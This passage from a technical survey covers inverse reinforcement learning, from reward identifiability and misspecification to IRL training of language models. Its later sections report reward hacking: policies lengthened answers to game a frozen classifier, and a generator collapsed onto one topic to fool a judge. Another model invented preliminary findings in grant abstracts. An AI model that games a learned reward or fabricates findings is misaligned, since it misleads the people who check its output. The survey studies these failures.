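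*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) proposes replacing decomposability with the condition that P − I has rank |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the optimal policy, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. Using random matrix theory, the paper shows that a large random P meets this condition with high probability, and that P − I then has one singular value at zero and all the others close to 1. It concludes that poor transfer is due to the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL and not to AIRL itself.

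However, the rank condition doesn't guarantee that the reward can be identified. Suppose there are only two actions, and they always have identical effects. The expert then picks each half of the time under any state-only reward, so the demonstrations contain no information about the reward, yet P can still satisfy the condition. P averages over the actions, but the equations above rely on the differences between them.

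The experiments are still useful. Zhang and colleagues compared two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO, which learns only from its current policy's samples, and SAC, which also reuses old ones. They tested every combination of the two for learning the reward and then training the new policy, on five transfers between mazes and between ants. Learning the reward with PPO and training the new policy with SAC came close to training on the true reward in all five. Using SAC to learn the reward worked badly. They attribute this to the variance of importance weights, but standard SAC doesn't use such weights, so the cause remains unclear. The expert sets were also large. Even the smaller of the two sizes they compared, 10,000, was five times the number of steps in the twenty recordings of the arm.

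The more general question is what a reward on states and actions can be. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), gives the full set of rewards that fit a maximum entropy policy π:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′) | s, a],

where V can be any function of the state. Choosing V = 0 gives the advantage. Even unlimited demonstrations leave one free number for each state.

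A second environment can remove this freedom. If the same expert, with the same reward, follows policy π₂ under different dynamics, then the formula must give the same r with π₂ and a second function V₂. With 16 states and four actions, there are 64 equations and 32 unknown values. These equations determine r up to a constant if the two sets of dynamics are different enough, but the second environment adds nothing if its dynamics are the same. Demonstrations with light and heavy plates could therefore help identify how much the expert cares about pressing hard, but only in states where the weight changes what the actions do.

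Rawat and Rust summarise several related results. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021) proved that for finite problems under the maximum entropy model, the reward can be identified only if the graph of states is coverable and aperiodic. Coverable roughly means that trajectories can reach the whole graph. The arm that alternates between a sink and a rack is periodic, which is why the rewards of the two groups can shift separately. Rolland and colleagues (2022) showed that demonstrations from several environments can guarantee transfer even when they don't fully identify the reward, because a new environment may not depend on the parts that remain unknown.

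Economists usually identify the reward by assuming that they know its value for one action in each state. Rawat and Rust describe how Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with AIRL for fiction published in instalments. Readers can always stop reading, and Lee and colleagues assume that the reward is zero when they stop and ever after. The formula then gives V(s) = −log π(stop | s).

For example, if 20% of readers stop before a chapter, V is 1.61 there. If 10% stop before the next one, V is 2.30. With γ = 0.9, the reward for reading the chapter is

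log 0.8 + 1.61 − 0.9 × 2.30 = −0.69.

Readers slightly dislike this chapter and continue because of what comes later, which we could not have learned from the 80% reading rate alone. If stopping has a different value from the one assumed, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though they fit the readers' behaviour perfectly.

### Experts who don't fit the model

All of this assumes that the expert follows the maximum entropy model, but some departures from it are harmless. For example, if the expert chooses actions more randomly than the model assumes, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α) for some α > 1, the method recovers r/α, which has the same optimal policy as r.

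A wrong discount factor can do more damage. Suppose an operator can put the plate in the nearest slot now, worth 1, or spend ten more steps reaching a better slot, worth 2. If the operator's γ is 0.9, the better slot is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70 at the time of the choice, so the operator uses the nearest slot slightly more often. A researcher who assumes γ = 0.99 and fixes the nearest slot's reward at 1 will infer that the better slot is worth 0.70 / 0.99¹⁰ = 0.77. The inferred reward fits the demonstrations exactly but ranks the two slots in the wrong order.

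In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2023) found that the standard models of demonstrator behaviour are robust to a wrong level of randomness but not to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) allowed small errors in the reward and still concluded that very mild misspecification can cause very large ones. These are worst-case results, so they don't establish how large the error is for a particular demonstrator, such as a person loading a dish rack.

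Systematic mistakes are another departure from the model. Maximum likelihood gives high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, so a mistake that most of them make looks like a preference. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid modelling the mistakes. They ask someone to declare a limit εₖ on how far demonstrator k falls short of the best possible return, and keep every reward r that satisfies

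(best normalised return under r) − Σ dₖ(s, a) r(s, a) ≤ εₖ for every k,

where dₖ is the demonstrator's normalised occupancy measure. Each demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of possible rewards can only shrink. Kim and colleagues prove that it can shrink to rewards under which the true optimal policy is optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy, provided that the demonstrators between them rule out the alternatives.

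They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew a different shortcut and none of the other 19. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy's return falls below the best possible return when both are measured under the learned reward, so lower is better.

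| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One shortcut each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| One shortcut each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |

In the second version, nineteen out of twenty demonstrators ignore any given shortcut, so the maximum entropy method infers that using it is a bad choice, however many demonstrators are included. The feasible set method instead combines what each demonstrator knows.

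This method requires knowing the limits εₖ. Setting a limit too low can exclude the true reward, while setting it too high rules out very few rewards. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. The constraints also allow a constant reward, under which every demonstrator is optimal. Kim and colleagues avoid this by choosing the reward under which the demonstrators outperform a known bad policy by the largest margin.

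### Testing a learned reward

The most direct test of whether a reward can be reused is to discard the policy and train a new one on the finished reward, first in the original environment and then with changed dynamics. Guided cost learning failed the first part, with success at a pouring task falling from 84.7% to 34%. Fu and colleagues describe the same problem in AIRL, where the reward can lose the signal it gave to earlier policies as training goes on, so a new policy may repeat their mistakes without penalty. They reduced the problem by training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one.

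Retraining takes time, and a bad result could be the fault of the reward or of the reinforcement learning algorithm. When the true reward is known, as in most benchmarks, it is also possible to compare the two rewards directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose the EPIC distance, which ignores differences due to shaping and scale. It first replaces each reward by

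C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)],

where S, A and S′ are random states and actions drawn independently of each other. If r includes a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the four parts of this formula cancel it. The distance between two rewards is then √((1 − c)/2), where c is the correlation between their transformed values over a chosen distribution of transitions. It is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

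In the example of the arm with two racks, with all states and actions equally likely in the comparison, the EPIC distance from the true reward is 0 if the shaping depends on the rack that the arm reaches. If the shaping is stored as a reward for turning left, the transformed rewards are uncorrelated and the distance is 0.71. EPIC pairs actions with random next states, so it does not take into account where turning left used to lead. This is suitable for someone who might swap the racks, but it overstates the difference between the rewards for someone who never will.

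Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much return a policy optimised for the learned reward can lose, whatever the dynamics. The limit depends on how well the chosen distribution covers the transitions that matter. In their point maze experiments, AIRL's rewards produced good policies in the original maze but poor ones when the wall moved, even when the reward depended only on the state. Retraining only in the original maze would have missed this problem, but the EPIC distance had already shown that the learned rewards were far from the true one.

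### Rewards that can train a new policy

Even a reward with the right optimal policy may be hard to learn from. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a task in which a point must move to the centre of a square. From four demonstrations, maximum entropy methods learned a reward that was high along the demonstrated paths but gave little guidance elsewhere. This is enough to imitate the demonstrations, but a policy that starts between two paths needs a reward that rises towards the centre.

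They therefore change what the reward is trained to do. Each round of BC-IRL has three steps:

1. Run the policy and improve it with one PPO update on the current reward.
2. Measure the squared difference between the improved policy's actions and the expert's on a batch of demonstrations.
3. Differentiate this error back through the policy update, and change the reward so that the update would have brought the policy closer to the expert.

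For example, suppose the policy pushes with a force of 0.2 where the expert uses 1, and the reward is ψ times the force. With a learning rate of 0.1, the policy update changes the force to 0.2 + 0.1ψ. The squared error is (0.1ψ − 0.8)², and its derivative at ψ = 0 is −0.16. Gradient descent therefore raises ψ, and the next policy update increases the force. This method evaluates the reward by its effect on learning, including in states that the policy reaches while exploring.

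On two continuous control tasks, policies trained on BC-IRL's rewards succeeded more than twice as often as the baselines in difficult new settings, such as unfamiliar starting points and goals. The method needs a policy update that can be differentiated with respect to the reward, which rules out SAC. Its objective also measures the reward's effect over only one update to the current policy, so it doesn't directly require the finished reward to train a policy from scratch.

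In *Hybrid-AIRL*, Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026) keep AIRL's objective and add behavioural cloning to the policy's loss. Since cloning quickly makes the policy resemble the expert, they also add noise to some of the policy's actions before passing them to the discriminator, so that the discriminator keeps learning about bad actions. They then trained new agents on the finished rewards. In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. AIRL's reward favoured pushing right almost everywhere, so the new agent never learned to rock. The agent trained on Hybrid-AIRL's reward reached the top.

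They also learned a reward from more than a million recorded decisions in two-player limit poker. An agent trained on Hybrid-AIRL's reward won 96 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the same kind of agent trained on the game's actual payoffs, while an agent trained on AIRL's reward lost 693. The big blind is a fixed bet, and professionals consider 50 thousandths a sizeable margin. The opponent was weak because it had trained against random play.

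These tests involve retraining in the same game, not transfer. Hybrid-AIRL's reward depends on both states and actions, so part of its success may come from encoding the expert's choices, as the advantage does. Its loss can also include the environment's true rewards for the expert's actions when they are available. This helped on MountainCar, but the poker result didn't use them. Silue and colleagues found that the amount of cloning that gives the best policy may not give the best reward.

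*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two causes of poor results when a policy is retrained on a recovered reward. The first is that modern methods often recover rewards that produce much weaker policies than the expert's, even in the environment where the demonstrations were recorded. Averaging several reward networks and slightly changing the training objective helped considerably with this problem. The second cause is that even a good reward may take a great deal of interaction with the environment to optimise.

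EvIL addresses the second problem by deliberately adding shaping back. It tries many slightly different shaping functions, trains policies with each, and moves towards the functions that made learning fastest. Because the added term has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), it can speed up training without changing which policy is best. On a range of continuous control tasks, new policies needed less interaction to train than with earlier methods, in both the original environments and changed ones. The search requires training many policies, so it makes most sense when that can happen in a simulator where interaction is plentiful and the final training has to happen somewhere interaction is more limited.

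## Learning rewards from demonstrations for language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which makes it a policy. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the text. The demonstrations are written answers, sometimes with the reasoning that led to them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a standard stage of training, is behavioural cloning on these answers.

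Most reward models for language models are trained on human comparisons, in which people pick the better of two answers. IRL has only the good answers, so it uses the policy's own samples in place of the rejected ones.

Text avoids several of the robot arm's difficulties. The dynamics are known and deterministic, so the maximum entropy model's simple trajectory formula is correct. The probability of an answer is exactly the product of its token probabilities. Training can restart from any point in a demonstration by giving the model the text up to that point. Sampling text takes less time than running a robot, but it still takes longer than SFT. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) reports 189 milliseconds for an SFT update of T5-base, a small Google model, and 443 milliseconds to sample a batch of text.

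With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are still about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible answers of 200 tokens. Datasets often contain only one demonstration per prompt, and the policy will almost never reproduce it word for word. Since the state includes everything written so far, two answers that begin differently never reach the same state again. A reward network therefore has to generalise from similar text, but the easiest ways to tell an expert's text from the policy's, such as length or punctuation, may have nothing to do with quality.

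### The gradient with a reference model

Language model training usually replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty, weighted by β, on the KL divergence from a reference model π_ref. This is typically the model as it was before the current stage of training. For a prompt x and an answer y, the optimal policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r_θ(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

This is the maximum entropy model with extra weight on answers that are already likely under the reference model. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) shows that the likelihood gradient is again the expert's average of ∇r_θ minus the policy's, now divided by β.

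The derivation covers models that reason before they answer. For these models, the probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, which has too many terms to compute. SFT on the answers alone avoids the sum by teaching the model to answer without reasoning. The IRL gradient needs only sampled answers, and reinforcement learning has to find the reasoning that produces good ones.

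Most of the methods below train the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt has no effect, so the unknown Z(x) can be ignored.

### Small changes to supervised fine-tuning

Wulfmeier and colleagues rewrote IQ-Learn as SFT with one extra term. For each token of a demonstration, their loss is

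λ [log π(aₜ | sₜ) + V(sₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁)]² − log π(aₜ | sₜ).

The term in square brackets is the reward implied by IQ-Learn, and at λ = 0 the method reduces to SFT. It can train on the demonstrations alone, and an update of T5-base takes 196 milliseconds, barely longer than with SFT.

On summarisation, translation and school mathematics, it brought small gains in task performance and larger gains in the diversity of the generated text. It also resisted overfitting on the smallest datasets, where SFT got worse as training continued. GAIL was much harder to use. It worked on the T5 models only when started from an SFT checkpoint, and was very difficult to stabilise on the larger PaLM 2 models.

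The implied rewards correlated somewhat with output quality. On summaries, their rank correlation with a standard measure of overlap with the reference summary was 0.64, compared with −0.05 for a reward taken from the SFT model. On mathematics problems, the correlation with correctness was only 0.17. These figures come from a version that also trained on some of the policy's own samples, which Wulfmeier and colleagues found important for consistent correlations.

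*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li et al., 2024) derives two algorithms from maximum likelihood IRL. The first, RFT, trains a separate reward network on the difference between demonstrations and policy samples, then trains the policy on that reward. The second, IRFT, uses β log(π/π_ref) as the reward, so it needs no extra network. It raises the probability of each demonstration and lowers that of an answer the model has just generated for the same prompt. SPIN, an earlier method, is the special case of IRFT in which the model generates answers only once per training round.

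RFT was tested on dialogues in which people had marked one reply as better, with training only on the better replies. After training, SFT gave the worse replies higher probability on average, while both IRL methods favoured the better ones. RFT's policy also scored higher than SFT's. However, the reward model that scored the policies had also selected the 10,000 training replies, so the selection added some information from human preferences to the training data.

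Starting from a seven-billion-parameter model that had already completed supervised fine-tuning, IRFT raised the average score on six public benchmarks from 59.48 to 61.03. Two rounds of SPIN reached 61.02, so generating new answers more often, as IRFT does, made almost no difference to the best result.

### A critic that scores reasoning token by token

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) learns a reward for whole chains of reasoning. In its method, R-AIRL, the discriminator is a copy of the policy's language model with a new final layer. At each token, it outputs a probability D that the text so far belongs to a good trace, and the reward is log D − log(1 − D). The paper compares three versions, which score only the last token (sparse), every fifteenth token (interval) or every token (dense).

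If the critic simply learned to separate expert traces from policy traces, it could rely on writing style. R-AIRL therefore labels its data differently from GAIL. The positive examples are the expert's traces plus any policy traces that reach the same final answer. The negative examples are policy traces with a different answer, plus expert traces with deliberate errors, such as a changed number or a plus sign turned into a minus. Training then runs as follows:

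1. Train the critic alone for 250 steps.
2. Sample eight traces per prompt from the policy, and add the positive and negative traces to two replay buffers that cover the 50 most recent batches.
3. Update the critic three times on balanced samples from these buffers.
4. Score the new traces, clip extreme token rewards, and average the rewards over each trace.
5. Update the policy once with GRPO, then return to step 2.

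The replay buffers and extra critic steps keep the critic from falling behind the policy. Clipping made little difference in a test on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, where accuracy ranged from 52% to 58% across six settings and training without clipping tied for the best result. Although the critic scores individual tokens, step 5 gives every token in a trace the same credit, so the policy gets no direct signal about which part of the trace was wrong.

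The table shows accuracy on held-out questions with the sparse reward. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MMLU-Pro contains difficult multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and MedReason contains medical exam questions. The last column shows results for reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers.

| Task | Model | SFT | R-AIRL | Checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
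| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 91.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 57.1% |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5% | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4% | 68.9% | 71.8% |

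R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of nine cases, but the margins of error were around two points, so only the three GSM8K gains are clear. Dense rewards were less stable, and on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B they produced a policy with 38.4% accuracy.

All three tasks have short final answers, and R-AIRL compares the model's answer with the expert's, which is also how one checks it. The method therefore uses much the same information as training on checked answers, although Fanconi and colleagues describe it as free of external verifiers. It scored lower than training on checked answers in all nine cases. When they removed the answer comparison in a test on a smaller model, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 56% to 31%, and the reward's correlation with correctness fell from 0.47 to 0.18. The comparison would not be available for an essay or a research plan, where no two good answers are identical.

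The learned reward is also useful after training. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 sampled traces beat a random choice in 26 of 27 combinations of task, model and reward type. On GSM8K, choosing by the sparse reward raised Qwen2.5-7B from 85.8% to 88.8%. For the SFT version of the same model, this method gained 6.0 points with two samples, too few for a majority vote to help much. With 16 samples, it gained 11.3 points, while taking the most common answer gained 15.6 and weighting the votes by the reward gained 16.4. Critics trained on one task and model also helped to rank another model's answers on other tasks, which is some evidence that the reward is reusable.

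A sharp drop in reward can show where reasoning goes wrong. In tests on correct GSM8K traces with one inserted error, the largest drop came within seven tokens of the error up to 86.1% of the time, compared with about 56% by chance. This test favours the critic because the inserted errors resembled those in its training data.

### Learning from final answers alone

Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, does without both the expert's reasoning and an explicit comparison of answers. A critic reads a question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, reasons about them, and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns 1 for picking correctly, and the policy earns 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer. Both get partial credit for a tie. If a tie earns the critic 0.55, for example, it should declare one unless it is more than 55% sure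 which answer is the expert's.

Without the pairs and ties, the critic could do no better than chance once the policy matched the expert, which would make the policy's reward noisy. On DeepMath, a set of varied mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 41.3% with the full method, 38.6% without ties and 36.9% without pairs. Removing either the critic's reasoning or its replay buffer lowered the score to about 35.5%, no better than SFT.

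*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) uses a simpler judge. Given the prompt and one final answer, it outputs the probability D that the answer comes from the reference set, and D itself is the reward. The judge doesn't reason, but it is a separate model that can be much larger than the policy. To keep it from distinguishing the policy's answers from reference answers too easily, training skips its updates while its recent accuracy is above a threshold.

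The table compares the two methods with the alternatives. In Countdown, the model must write a calculation that reaches a target number from given integers, and in Countdown-Code it must do the same inside a small program. In the last task, the model must convert a text description of a molecule's structure into its chemical formula, for example CCO (ethanol) into C₂H₆O.

| Task | Method | SFT | Learned reward | Checked answers |
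|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | RARO, 1.5B model | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath | RARO, 7B model | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Four-digit multiplication | RAL, 4B judge | 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Countdown-Code | RAL, 32B judge | 44.9% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Chemical formulas | RAL, 32B judge | 94.5% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

Bou and colleagues' method, RAL, matched or beat training on checked answers, but they trained it for longer, and its leads in multiplication and Countdown-Code are within the margins of error. Results depended heavily on the judge's size. Accuracy in multiplication was 86.1% with a 0.6-billion-parameter judge, and the score on Countdown-Code was 71.8% with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

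A learned judge can do better than a perfect checker because it can give partial credit. If all the sampled formulas are wrong, a checker scores each of them zero, and GRPO gets no training signal from the group. The judge may give a formula with one hydrogen atom too many a higher score than one with the wrong elements. In all three tasks, its scores tended to be higher for answers closer to the correct one.

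Both methods also work on tasks without a checker. GPT-5 preferred poems by RARO's seven-billion-parameter model to the expert's 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for SFT. Bou and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, with a 235-billion-parameter judge, to write abstracts for US health research grants from their titles. Scientists shown a real and a generated abstract mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, compared with 44% before training and 21–37% for abstracts by leading commercial models. Other language models judging the trained model's abstracts made this mistake 35% of the time.

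An abstract's ability to fool a reader is a poor measure of the quality of a grant proposal. The model received only a title, so it invented the preliminary findings in its abstracts. Because real abstracts describe such findings, rewarding the model for resembling them encourages convincing fabrication. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the generator and the judge.

### How policies exploit the learned reward

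A policy can raise a learned reward without improving its answers. The clearest measurements of this effect come from PARED, a method whose reward is simple enough to inspect. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) introduces the method, which describes each answer by eight numbers, including its length, its topics, and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A logistic classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their products to separate demonstrations from policy samples. The reward is log D, where D is the classifier's output.

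They first fitted the classifier once, froze it, and used it to train a policy that had already completed SFT. The classifier had learned to rate longer answers as more likely to be the expert's. The policy's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens on average, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier rated a random demonstration above a random policy answer only 7.6% of the time. Another language model judged the trained policy's answers better than the original model's in 58.1% of decided comparisons, down from 79.0% after SFT alone.

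Refitting the classifier during training prevented this. Length stayed near 648 tokens, and the win rate rose to 85.8%. Removing length from the eight numbers worked almost as well, with win rates of 83.7% for the frozen classifier and 84.6% for the refitted one. But someone has to identify the faulty feature first, which is much harder inside a neural reward network.

Bou and colleagues saw a more extreme failure with a fixed judge. They showed a frozen commercial model a real abstract and a generated one, asked it which was real, and rewarded the generator when the judge chose wrongly. The reward kept rising, but at the end 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. This judge had never trained on the reference abstracts, though its prompt said they were biomedical. A judge that trained alongside the generator steered it to biomedical topics without reducing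 their variety.

Retraining the judge limits exploitation but doesn't end it. In the grant experiment, the judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell when the generator found features that caused it to make errors, then recovered as the judge learned to recognise them. The judge also trained on old abstracts so that earlier exploits wouldn't start working again. Fanconi and colleagues found that the reward sometimes rose while accuracy on held-out questions did not, especially with dense rewards. A rising reward is therefore not evidence of progress without a separate measure of quality.

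### Recovering the reward of a trained model

Researchers can also use IRL to infer what a language model's training rewarded, by treating the trained model as the expert. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Insights from the Inverse* on two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained the models with a known reward for avoiding toxic language, so that they could compare the recovered reward with it.

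The learned reward is a linear function of the original model's internal representation of a text. Training pushes the score of a non-toxic output from the trained model above that of a toxic output from the original model, and pairs scored in the wrong order count double. The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. On toxicity benchmarks, new models fine-tuned on the recovered rewards matched or outperformed those trained on the true reward.

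This is weaker evidence of recovery than it seems, because the method chooses non-toxic examples for one side and toxic ones for the other. A classifier could learn to detect toxicity from that selection alone, whatever the model's training had rewarded. The recovered rewards were also slightly more accurate than the true reward, which would not happen if they were faithful copies of it. An auditor who didn't know the model's objective could not sort its outputs this way.

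The difficulty is clearer in a simpler test on sentences ending in a pleasant or toxic adjective, where the rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was 0.40. Precision was about 0.75 with the full data and 0.64 without toxic examples. Joselowitz and colleagues also stress that a model's behaviour doesn't uniquely identify its reward.

### Whether supervised fine-tuning is enough

A simple theoretical argument supports stopping at SFT. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes maximum likelihood IRL as SFT with the added constraint that the policy be optimal for some reward. But any policy π that gives every answer some probability is optimal for the reward β log(π/π_ref). If the reward network is flexible enough, the constraint excludes none of these policies, so both methods have the same best policy.

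An example from Li and colleagues shows how SFT and IRL can differ. A model can give three answers, the reference model assigns them equal probability, and the only demonstration is the third. SFT moves all the probability to the third answer, while IRL with rewards between 0 and 2β gives it 79% and leaves the rest to the other two. This difference comes entirely from the limit on the reward. Without the limit, the reward for the third answer would grow forever, as it did for the arm whose ten demonstrations all chose the same slot.

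The usual argument against SFT is that its errors compound. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* cites a bound on the loss from behavioural cloning that grows with the square of the task's length. A robot arm can learn from its own samples how to return to the expert's path, but a language model can't delete a wrong word. Wulfmeier and colleagues give this as the reason sampling from the policy barely improved IQ-Learn's accuracy. Models that reason before they answer are less limited in this way because they can write a correction. On Countdown, RARO's model learned to try a combination, reject it when the result was too high and try another, which the SFT model did not do.

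The experiments suggest that SFT fails mainly when the demonstrations leave out the reasoning. SFT scored 0.5% on multiplication when trained on the products alone. On DeepMath, SFT on answers lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 44.2% to 42.3%. Having the model write its own reasoning for each expert answer before SFT raised accuracy to 48.6%, still well below RARO's 57.5%. SFT beat both RAL and training on checked answers on chemical formulas, which need less explicit reasoning. When the demonstrations included reasoning, R-AIRL had a clear advantage only on GSM8K.

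IRL also works well after SFT on the same demonstrations. With 4,000 demonstrations, SFT won 79.0% of comparisons, while PARED won 72.1% when it started from the original model and 85.8% when it started from the SFT model. With 500, SFT won 57.9%, and PARED won about 65% from either starting point. On a different set of prompts and demonstrations, PARED did better without SFT (71.7%) than after it (66.6%), and both beat SFT alone (56.1%). Other language models wrote all of these demonstrations, and a single language model judged the results, so they may not carry over to demonstrations written by people.
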